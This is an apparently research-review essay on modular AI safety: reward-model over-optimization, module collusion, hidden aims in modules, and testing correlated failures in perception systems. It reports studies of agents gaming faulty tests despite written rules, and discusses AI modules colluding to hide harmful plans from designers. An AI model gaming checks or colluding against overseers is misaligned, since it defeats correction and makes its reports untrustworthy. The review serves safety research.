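It isn't enough for the scorer to be right on average for options of every true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer makes normal errors on options worth between −1 and 1 and none on any others. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, so stronger selection stops helping. (They give the limiting true value as 0, but it should be 1, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach the same score.)

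*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when a planner picks the highest-scoring of N options whose true values have upper and lower limits.

| Scorer's errors | Expected true value of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true value | Approaches the best possible |
| Exponential tail, independent of true value | Levels off above the average |
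| Heavy tail, independent of true value | Returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for the worst options | Can fall below the average |

The last case is the most worrying for safety, because choosing by score can be worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where choosing by score backfired, the scorer still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time. The case is also plausible, because a scorer trained on sensible brackets may be least accurate on bizarre ones, many of which will be weak.

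Average accuracy can easily miss this problem. When a planner picks the best of 64 options, about half of its choices come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to the top 0.01% would rarely affect its choices until it compared thousands of options, so a planner that passes a test with 100 options may still fail with 10,000.

### Experiments with learned scorers

Developers score answers with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early systematic study of how much search makes these scores unreliable. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" score of any answer. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements. Then they either picked the answer that a small model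 rated highest out of n, or trained a language model to produce answers that the small model rated highly.

With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's rating continued to climb. For the best of n answers, the true score followed:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, which increases with n, and α and β depend on the scorer. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better true scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

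Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true score would then always rise with the rating. Heavy-tailed errors could, but Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found ratings that looked roughly normal, at least in the tiny fraction of possible texts they could check. They think it more likely that errors depend on true value.

More training data helps, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the allowed KL divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement achievable with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The dependence on M fitted the paper's experiments well, with M between 600 and 300,000. For a planner that takes the best of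 n options, K is about log n − 1, so the number of options worth comparing grows at most roughly in proportion to the training data.

Written criteria don't prevent the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI judge that scored each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, periodically graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% and then declined slightly, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge wouldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions.

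These criteria resemble a specification in that people could read every one of them. But a model might satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a neat list, whatever the list contained. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. On the scientific questions, this reduced the fall to between 16 and 18 points.

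Not every scorer fails like this. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with up to 32 answers to choose from. The answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model gave the best results when it chose between two programs, and using three others was worse than choosing at random. Harder tasks may be riskier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that search guided by a learned checker started ahead of repeated sampling but fell behind as the number of samples grew, especially on difficult problems.

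### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer options. When a planner picks the best of n options, no option becomes more than n times as likely as it was before the selection. If one bracket design in a million is disastrous, the best of 1,000 will be disastrous at most one time in 1,000, however bad the scorer is. A KL penalty doesn't set such a limit, because a model can make a very rare answer billions of times more likely while barely increasing the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, taking the best of n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

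The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how often the generator produces disasters. A limit also means giving up good options. Gui and colleagues set a limit for each combination using half the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always taking the best of 32, this raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point overall. Setting the limits required answers that someone had already marked right or wrong.

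### Pessimistic scores

Designers can also lower the scores of unfamiliar options. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict the scorer's internal data on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from each score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with the number of options that worked best and then with 512.

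| Choice based on | Mathematics, best | Mathematics, 512 | Other reasoning, best | Other reasoning, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on mathematics tasks but not on the other reasoning tasks. On those, ignoring the scorer and taking the most familiar answer worked best, so using this scorer made the results worse. The penalty also can't correct errors on options that look familiar, and it lowers the scores of good new ideas. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) therefore adjust the amount of pessimism for each question according to how the scores are distributed.

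### Several scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces the curse if their errors differ. For the 1,000 equally strong brackets, five scorers with independent errors would lower the winner's average score from 3.2 to 1.4. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the score would fall only to 2.5, and even an unlimited number of scorers would lower it only to 2.3. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share. If every scorer overrates hollow brackets by the same amount, they will agree perfectly, so the designers need an outside check, such as breaking a few brackets.

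Disagreement between scorers can still reveal errors they don't share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using disagreement as a warning sign for planners that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions, because the search can find actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a group of five robot models that shared 89% of their weights. Replacing them with five separately trained models made disagreement about twice as good a guide to the size of the error, though still not good enough to give reliable error margins.

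### Retraining the scorer

A scorer makes many of its worst mistakes on options unlike its training examples, so designers can collect the options the planner picks, have people judge them, and retrain the scorer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this on small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a larger reward model replacing the human judges. The gap between the scorer's ratings and the larger model's narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

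The most reliable approach was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart the language model from its original version each time. When the researchers instead continued training a model that had already learned to exploit the scorer, the model often failed to recover, even with a better scorer.

Retraining also means the modules are no longer strictly separate, because the planner now determines which examples the scorer learns from, and the scorer's remaining mistakes influence what the planner chooses next. People still supply the right answers, so the score's meaning needn't drift as it can in joint training. But after several rounds, the scorer may be accurate only for the kinds of options this planner tends to find, and engineers who install a better planner may have to start the process again.

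## Can modules fail on purpose, or safe modules combine into an unsafe system?

A planner can exploit a scorer's mistakes without any aim beyond finding the highest score. A more capable module might have aims of its own, and could give wrong outputs to further them. We couldn't then rely on its measured error rate, because it might be right on a million test inputs and still give a wrong output on the one input where doing so helped it. A wheel detector is too simple for this, so the concern applies to modules with harder jobs, such as understanding language or planning.

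### Modules that contain more than their job requires

A module's specification covers its outputs, not how it produces them. In *Intelligence modules*, Armstrong pointed out that a program for parsing language could be a general intelligence motivated to understand language. Such a parser might pass every parsing test, so its module error would be zero. It would behave differently only when good parsing conflicted with its motivation. For instance, it might deliberately misread a request so that the user would explain further, giving it more language to understand.

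Armstrong's first remedy is Drexler's idea of making each module as short as its purpose allows. Designers could also check that the function a module computes is no more complicated than its task. They could also require that a few changes to a module's program not be enough to give it other abilities. Someone could turn the intelligent parser into a general model-builder just by changing its motivation, whereas a narrow parser would probably need rewriting. In a harsher version of this test, designers imagine an AI with the opposite motivation that is allowed to flip a limited number of bits in the module. They reject the module if that AI could use it as a seed for itself. Armstrong also wanted a module to do worse if the world it describes changed substantially, but not if the same information arrived in a different form.

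These remedies can work against each other. The shortest program that can handle a wide range of sentences may be a general learner, and Drexler uses shortness to obtain one. Armstrong warned that the usual methods against overfitting would need careful adjustment to avoid pushing modules towards general abilities.

Drexler therefore adds two steps after each specialist has learned its subject. Engineers distill the specialist again to keep only what its tasks need, and this can remove its ability to learn. They also restart it from the same stored state for every task, so it can't carry knowledge from one task to the next. But Drexler concedes that in some subjects it is hard to judge how much a specialist could infer from what people have taught it.

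Unneeded functions can do harm even in software with no aims. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five accidents, two of which involved functions that the mission didn't need. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that served no purpose after takeoff. On the first flight, in 1996, an unexpected value in this function made the main guidance computer and its backup shut down, as designed, and the rocket broke up. In 1999, a Titan rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong number for a filter. The satellite's manufacturer had decided that the filter was unnecessary but kept it for consistency.

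### Does keeping modules small help?

Ought, a small AI lab, was asked about excess abilities in its *AMA*, a public question session on 9 August 2022. Its research assistant, Elicit, splits a question into steps and gives them to language models that Ought doesn't train together on the final answer. For example, to find out whether a medical study was double-blind, Elicit might ask whether the participants and the researchers knew who had received a placebo. It would eventually break these questions down into ones as small as whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

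One questioner, Yonatan Cale, worried that the sub-modules would be misaligned, meaning they would pursue something their designers didn't intend. Cale asked whether Ought meant to reduce this risk by limiting the sub-modules' computing power and memory. Cale also asked why, if short running times or human feedback could make a black-box module safe, they wouldn't work for a whole black-box AI.

Ought gave two reasons why modules should be easier to make safe. Smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and are easier to interpret. Narrow tasks are easier to specify, so developers can collect plenty of feedback on the kinds of input the module will receive and search more thoroughly for its weaknesses. For example, checking whether a model has correctly identified a placebo in one paragraph is much easier than checking its assessment of a whole field of medicine.

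This is a good answer, but Ought argued only that limited computing power and memory make models less likely to hide extensive knowledge from people, which was its main concern. Small models also now have abilities that only much larger ones had in 2022, so small size restricts a model less than it did then. Nor did Ought expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely. According to Ought's co-founder, who posts as stuhlmueller, training by decomposition may be safer if it can scale as well as end-to-end training, but if it can't, developers will have a reason to use larger modules.

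Barnes's general imitator would lose most of this protection. If one large model serves as every module, the wheel module also contains whatever the model has learned about language, people and computers. Many AI agents already work this way, using a general language model that receives a narrow instruction at each step.

A written specification therefore can't reveal excess abilities unless it also limits the module's size, training data or internal workings. But a readable interface limits what those abilities can affect. A module that can pass on only a list of locations in an image has far fewer ways to do harm than one that can write arbitrary text or run programs. Rounding the module's output also helps, as it does with concept scores.

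### Could modules cooperate against their designers?

Several modules with unwanted aims could do more damage if they worked together, for example if one proposed a harmful plan and the modules meant to criticize it kept quiet. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that designers can readily prevent such collusion, even among question-answering systems much more capable than people. The argument, adapted from an earlier report, compares conditions that help collusion with conditions that disrupt it:

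| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
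| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that good engineering already favors the right-hand column. Designers get better answers by having different systems propose ideas and criticize them. They keep connections sparse to avoid unwanted dependencies, and they use fixed models without memory because these give consistent results. They can also teach each system only what its task requires.

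Suppose a harmful plan can succeed only if every module goes along with it, and each does so 90% of the time. If their choices are independent, ten modules will all go along 35% of the time, and fifty will do so 0.5% of the time. But if all fifty are copies of one model with the same information, they may all make the same choice, which would keep the figure near 90%. This defence against deliberate failure therefore relies on independence, as voting does.

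Critics can most easily challenge Drexler's argument when the systems are copies of the same model, because a copy has little reason to act against another copy. A defender can answer that designers should count copies as a single source of information and use models with different origins when a job needs a second opinion. That would help, but even models from different companies share much of their training text.

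Adding modules can also make collusion more likely. Suppose any three modules can cause a disaster together, and each is independently willing with a probability of 10%. The chance that a system contains enough willing modules is 0.1% with three modules and 59% with thirty. Adding modules makes collusion harder only if the plan needs nearly all of them.

Other critics argue that very capable systems would do better by cooperating with one another, even if their aims differ. Two systems that need the same computers for different purposes would both do better by sharing them than if people switched both systems off. Only exactly opposed aims would remove this benefit, and these critics doubt that anyone can reliably train such aims into a neural network. Sufficiently capable systems might also predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages.

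A defender can reply that this takes a lot of knowledge. A module that receives one engineering problem, starts from the same stored state each time and never learns what happened to its answer has little basis for predicting the other modules. It also can't easily tell a real task from a test. Drexler's argument requires only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that wouldn't does not refute it. But designers have to choose a particular arrangement, and the theory gives no estimate of how likely it is to work.

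The critics point out that modules assigned to catch each other's deceptions have to reason about minds and deception. A module that only designs brackets doesn't need this knowledge, and both Drexler's 2015 plan and Barnes's procedure are meant to keep it out. Mutual checks therefore add abilities that the designers would otherwise prefer to leave out.

Written specifications list every connection between modules, so engineers can see which modules are able to communicate, but not whether they would cooperate. A readable interface will expose an obviously strange message, but a false answer in the correct format may look like an honest mistake or a right answer.

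### Misbehavior that spreads without a plan

One module can make another misbehave without the two planning it together. Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) studied how cheating spreads between AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the supplied tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by having the program return the wrong answer for that input.

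When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, and an automatic label showed whether each program had passed the tests and been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

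Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any "accepted" labels, and Vaid had planted one agent in each network that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

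The result also depends on the model. Most of the agents (16,129) were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. With one accepted cheat in the file, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents 58% instead of 17%. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem in which honest work was certain to fail a test, an unusually strong incentive to cheat. In most experiments, Vaid also supplied the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

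The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behavior outside the laboratory that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, although the agents may already have been trying to cheat.

This isn't collusion in Drexler's sense, because the agents had no secret plan or shared aim. But similar agents acted repeatedly and could see each other's work, which are conditions listed in the left-hand column of the table. The result also undermines any estimate of a system's reliability that multiplies the error rates of agents tested alone. An agent that cheats 7% of the time by itself may cheat more than 90% of the time in a team, and the agents in that team will tend to cheat together.

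The evidence applies less directly to modules with narrow interfaces. Vaid's agents could read whole programs, so they learned that a teammate had cheated and how to do it. A wheel module that passes on only a list of places can't send the next module a method for cheating. If the next module also has fixed weights and keeps no memory between pictures, what it receives can't change how it processes later pictures.

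One experiment limited what one agent passed to the next. Agents solved a first problem, then a new one that started with an empty file. When the same agent solved both in a single conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. This suggests that passing on less information reduces the spread of cheating. However, the notes were still free text, and the experiment tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem, not whether an agent copies a cheat on the same one.

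A very small signal can still have a large effect if the receiving module is a general language model. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when a yes-or-no label was "accepted" rather than "rejected". Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Readable specifications and interfaces didn't stop the cheating here, even though every agent had the rule in writing and the cheats were visible. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, cheated too. Agents can learn a violation from the same record that lets people discover it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread, which would mean letting people read more than the agents can.

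Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82% if the file already showed it as accepted.

### Sound parts, unsafe whole

Even if no module is deceptive and each does only its own job, the assembled system can be dangerous. Drexler warned in 2015 that engineers could combine safe components into risky systems, and that the plan's techniques alone could not ensure safety. Circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out the means to a given end, so a system built on the recommended pattern could still pose an unacceptable risk.

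Suppose one module lists possible actions, another predicts their results, and a third scores those results against a goal. Each module only answers questions. If engineers connect the three in a loop and send the highest-scoring action to a factory's machines, the system will pursue the goal, even though pursuing a goal is not in any module's specification.

Cale similarly worried in the Ought session that the sub-models together might become very effective at carrying out requests in ways people hadn't meant. Cale then asked whether it helped that Elicit only gives advice. Ought replied that its long-term case for safety didn't depend on this, because for a sufficiently general AI there is little difference between giving advice and taking action.

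Some alignment researchers point out that engineers understand each transistor in a computer and how to connect them, but this doesn't tell them what a neural network running on that computer has learned. Others reply that people routinely build huge, understandable systems, such as well-organized software, from understandable parts. These positions are compatible. Designers can connect parts in ways that keep the whole understandable, but this takes work beyond making each part understandable, and it takes more when the parts are small and numerous.

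Leveson, who had tested N-version programming with Knight, studies the same problem in engineering. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* uses the term "system accident" for an accident that arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of one component. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, so testing the parts alone cannot establish it. Leveson found that in most of the spacecraft accidents she examined, the components had worked as specified.

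NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared while landing in December 1999, is probably an example of safe modules combining into an unsafe system. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The lander might tip over if its engines didn't stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, so the software was designed to shut them down as soon as it detected a landing.

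Engineers knew that the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the ground. According to Easterbrook (2001), the whole system was required to ignore these signals, but the software requirements didn't describe them. As some protection against false signals, the software accepted a touchdown only if the signal lasted for two consecutive readings, but the false signal from at least one leg probably lasted that long.

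Nothing happened at first, because the software wasn't yet using the sensor data to control the engines. At an altitude of 40 metres it began to do so, with the false touchdown still in its memory. It shut down the engines, and the lander fell, hitting the surface at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h). This account is a reconstruction that no flight data confirms. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the evidence for an early shutdown as compelling, but other causes remain possible.

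The engineers expected the sensor's false signal and had decided that another part of the system should handle it, though one could still call it a module error. The software met its written requirements, and stopping the engines immediately after a touchdown signal was the right response to a real landing. The danger came from the combination of a known quirk in the sensor, a sentence missing from the software's requirements, and a memory that carried the signal from one stage of the descent to the next.

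This system had written specifications, an advantage over an opaque network, and someone who compared the system requirements with the software requirements might have noticed the missing sentence. The interface was readable too, but a touchdown signal looks the same whether the leg has just unfolded or just landed, so reading it wouldn't have helped without knowing the stage of the descent.

Such comparisons become harder as systems grow. Twenty modules form 190 pairs, which a team could examine one by one, but they also form 1,140 groups of three, and each group may behave differently at different stages of use. Leveson argues that software now lets people build systems whose interactions they can't fully anticipate. A requirement on the whole system can cover some interactions that nobody foresaw. If the lander had also required an estimated altitude close to zero before stopping its engines,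 a false signal at 40 metres would probably have done no harm, whatever caused it.

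## How could independence and graceful failure be tested?

To test the claim on the car detector, a team would need perhaps 10,000 pictures that none of the modules saw in training, including many taken at dusk, in rain and facing a low sun. New labellers should mark the wheels, windows, bodies and cars in each test picture, because the people who labelled the training pictures might repeat their own mistakes. The team also has to decide beforehand which results would count as safety failures, or it may be tempted to call every bad result a performance failure.

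### Measuring errors on the same pictures

The team starts by testing each module alone. The wheel, window and body modules receive the pictures, while the car module receives correct reports written by people, so its score reflects only its own mistakes. The team records the size and direction of every error so that the averages will show any shared bias, which correlations can't detect.

Next, the team compares the modules picture by picture. Suppose the wheel and window modules are each wrong on 500 of the 10,000 pictures. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25 pictures, give or take ten. If both are wrong on 250, something links the errors, and sorting the pictures by light and weather may show what it is. If joint errors are no more common than expected by chance within the dusk pictures and within the daylight pictures, lighting explains the link. The errors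 are still dependent in use, but the designers know to work on how the modules handle lighting.

The team should also check whether the sizes of the errors, ignoring direction, are correlated, because large errors can occur together even when the signed errors are uncorrelated. With 10,000 pictures, the team can measure a correlation to within about 0.02. That is precise enough for three modules, but with a thousand modules, a correlation of 0.02 would multiply the variance of the total by about 21.

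Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly failures were correlated in pairs of small networks that recognized handwritten letters or objects in photographs. When both networks were trained on the same pictures, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate pictures lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, but also made them less accurate. Using different designs or starting weights made almost no difference.

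They then sorted the pictures by how uncertain the networks were. Even among the most uncertain eighth, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45, so difficulty, as measured by the networks' own uncertainty, doesn't explain all of it. An extra training penalty could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. These networks all did the same job, so modules with different jobs, such as detecting wheels and windows, might be less correlated. Still, the experiment shows that a team can't assume two networks are independent just because it trained them separately on different data.

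### Adding errors on purpose

The team can measure how much each kind of mistake matters, which natural errors don't show, by giving the car module correct reports with known errors added. It might move every wheel by 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 pixels, or delete one wheel, and record how the car score changes. The slope of the car score plotted against the size of the error is the gain, and a sudden jump reveals a threshold. The team then adds errors to two or three reports at once. If the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the car module is sensitive to that combination.

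Pan and colleagues inject errors in a similar way in their simulated vehicle. A program intercepts the data passing between two stages and, at chosen times and with a chosen probability, adds noise to an image or removes some lidar points.

To test whether modules would fail together, testers have to add faults at the sensor and see how each module responds. Adding errors between modules can't show this, because the testers choose when each one fails. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a free toolkit for adding sensor faults, with 41 kinds of camera fault, 27 of lidar fault and 26 of radar fault. Each kind has four severity levels and can occur in bursts. The toolkit labels every faulty frame, so testers can match each module's errors to the fault that caused them.

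The team also measures how much harm coinciding errors do. It runs the car module twice, first on the other modules' real reports and then on reports in which each module's errors have been moved to different but similar pictures. Each module makes as many errors in the second run as in the first, but they coincide only by chance. If the system misses 60 cars in the first run and 10 in the second, about 50 of the misses are due to errors coinciding more often than they would by chance. If the two counts match, any dependence between the errors does little harm in this system.

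Finally, the team compares random combinations of errors with the worst combination that a search program can find within the same size limits. If n modules make errors of equal size and the gain is 1, the worst combination shifts the score about √n times as far as a typical random one. Arithmetic alone produces a gap of this size, but a much larger one would mean that the system amplifies particular combinations. The team should also report how long the program searched, because Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary did more damage the longer it searched. The worst case matters most if the system contains a planner or if someone might attack it. Possenti and colleagues mention DriveFI, a tool that already searches industrial driving software for the faults most harmful to safety.

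### Results for and against the claim

For a vehicle that brakes for cars, the worst result is a confident report of an empty road when there is a car ahead. Dymond describes a suitable measure, the E99 error, which is the error rate among answers a classifier gives with 99% certainty. A system that degrades gracefully will miss more cars in heavier rain, but it should also become less certain, so that the vehicle can slow down.

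| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the same pictures | Coincide about as often as chance predicts | Coincide many times as often |
| Added errors of growing size | Harm grows gradually | Harm jumps at some size |
| Errors moved to other pictures | Harm stays about the same | Harm falls sharply |
| Search for the worst combination | Harm levels off near the arithmetic limit | Harm keeps growing with more search |
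| Faults added at the camera | Certainty falls along with accuracy | The system confidently reports an empty road |

One repeatable case in which an ordinary module error makes the vehicle drive into a car would refute the claim that errors only make this system less capable. Good results in every row, however, would support the claim only for this detector, in conditions like those of the test. To show that separate training was responsible, the team would also have to train a second detector jointly on the same pictures and run the same tests on it.

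### A hundred images

Barnes's first experiment is a much smaller version of this, in which people stand in for neurons in a vision network on about 100 images. A person replacing a neuron that detects curves would enter a number for whether there are curves at each place in the picture, while a person replacing one that detects dogs would look only at the labelled neurons in the layer before it. Barnes suggested repeating the test afterwards with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in place of the people.

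It isn't clear that anyone has run this exact experiment. Nushi and colleagues came close by having people correct individual components of a captioning system, and Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with code, but neither group measured whether the errors of different replacements coincide.

A hundred images would reveal a large loss of accuracy, but not a small one. If a replacement turns eight right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, measured accuracy falls by six points, but the true fall could be between almost nothing and about 12 points. Joint errors are even harder to measure, unless the errors always coincide. If two replacements are each wrong on 5% of images, and their errors coincide twice as often as chance predicts, there is about a 60% chance that a hundred images will contain no joint error. If their errors coincide ten times as often as chance predicts,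 that probability falls to about 8%.

Using CLIP would make it easy to test 10,000 images, but if it replaced every neuron, their errors would be correlated because they would all share CLIP's blind spots. A different person should stand in for each neuron for the same reason. Otherwise, someone who mistakes a muff for a dog would make the same mistake for the ear, snout and fur neurons.

### Why rare failures escape testing

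A module that fails with probability p on each trial passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. That probability drops to 5% when N is about 3/p. So if a module passes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If it fails once during the test, they need about 4.7/p trials for the same confidence, or 4,700 in this example.

Suppose two modules each pass 3,000 trials. Multiplying their failure limits of one in 1,000 gives a joint failure rate below one in a million, but only if the failures are independent. (Being 95% confident in both limits at once would take about 3,700 trials per module.) Without assuming independence, the testers know only that the modules fail together less than once in 1,000 trials. Testing the one-in-a-million figure directly would take three million trials.

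If the true joint failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the product of the modules' individual failure rates, then 3,000 trials on the same inputs have only a 26% chance of including a joint failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 trials.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) worked through the consequences for aircraft, where the requirement can be one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Redundancy might avoid such a long test, but that depends on whether the programs fail independently. If three programs vote once a second and each is wrong once in a million votes, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if their errors are independent, but could fail as often as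 once in 100 hours if they are not.

A long test can also mislead. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely include no joint failure. Engineers who therefore assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can expose dependence between unreliable programs, but Butler and Finelli conclude that for very reliable ones, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

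Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If engineers have no opinion about a system's failure rate before testing, then after t hours without a failure they should put the chance of another t hours without one at only 50%. Repairs add to the problem because each one can introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run. A team that retrains a module would face the same problem.

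A method's good track record gives only limited assurance that it will work again. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A way of training modules that had produced nearly independent errors in 20 projects out of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of failing to do so in the next one.

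Measuring the correlation instead of the joint failures doesn't save much work either. Gottschalk and colleagues show that two modules that each fail with probability p fail together with a probability of about:

p² + ρp

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. If p is one in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. The second term would equal the first only if ρ were 0.001. Confirming a correlation that small takes about 2.7 million trials, nearly as many as the direct test.

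Testers need fewer pictures if they know what causes the joint failures. If these happen only at dusk, and dusk makes up 1% of driving, 30,000 dusk pictures can replace three million ordinary ones. This doesn't help with causes nobody has thought of.

Error injection can also reduce the amount of testing needed when one module acts on another's output. For example, an accident might require the perception module to miss a hazard and the driving module to handle that miss badly. Testers can estimate how often misses occur from ordinary trials, then inject thousands of misses to measure how often the driving module handles them badly. Multiplying the two rates estimates how often both failures happen together. This doesn't require assuming independence, because the second rate is measured only in cases where a miss has occurred.

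*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses rates of this kind in a simulation. In one run, the driving module fails on one hazard in a million when perception works, and on one in 1,000 when it doesn't. The researchers chose these rates, but injection could be used to measure them. The injected misses have to resemble real ones. Many real misses happen in fog, which also leaves the driving module less time to react, so injecting misses on a clear day would make the system look safer than it is.

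### Mobileye's argument for multiplying

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies on independence to make testing practical. The company explains its argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets a goal of no more than one accident caused by the vehicle per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, about as long as 3.3 million American cars are driven in a year.

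The proposed alternative is to build three sensing subsystems with different technologies and let them vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The paper assumes that two subsystems make the same type of mistake together at most c times as often as independent ones would, so full independence isn't required. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger and at most p of reporting a false one, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². With c equal to 1, p can be about 1.3 in 100,000, so by the 3/p rule each subsystem needs about 230,000 hours without a failure. The paper describes this as a reduction from about 10⁹ examples to about 10⁵.

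Mobileye later settled on two subsystems. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, it built one development vehicle that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. Its page about safety methods describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* estimates that validation needs tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

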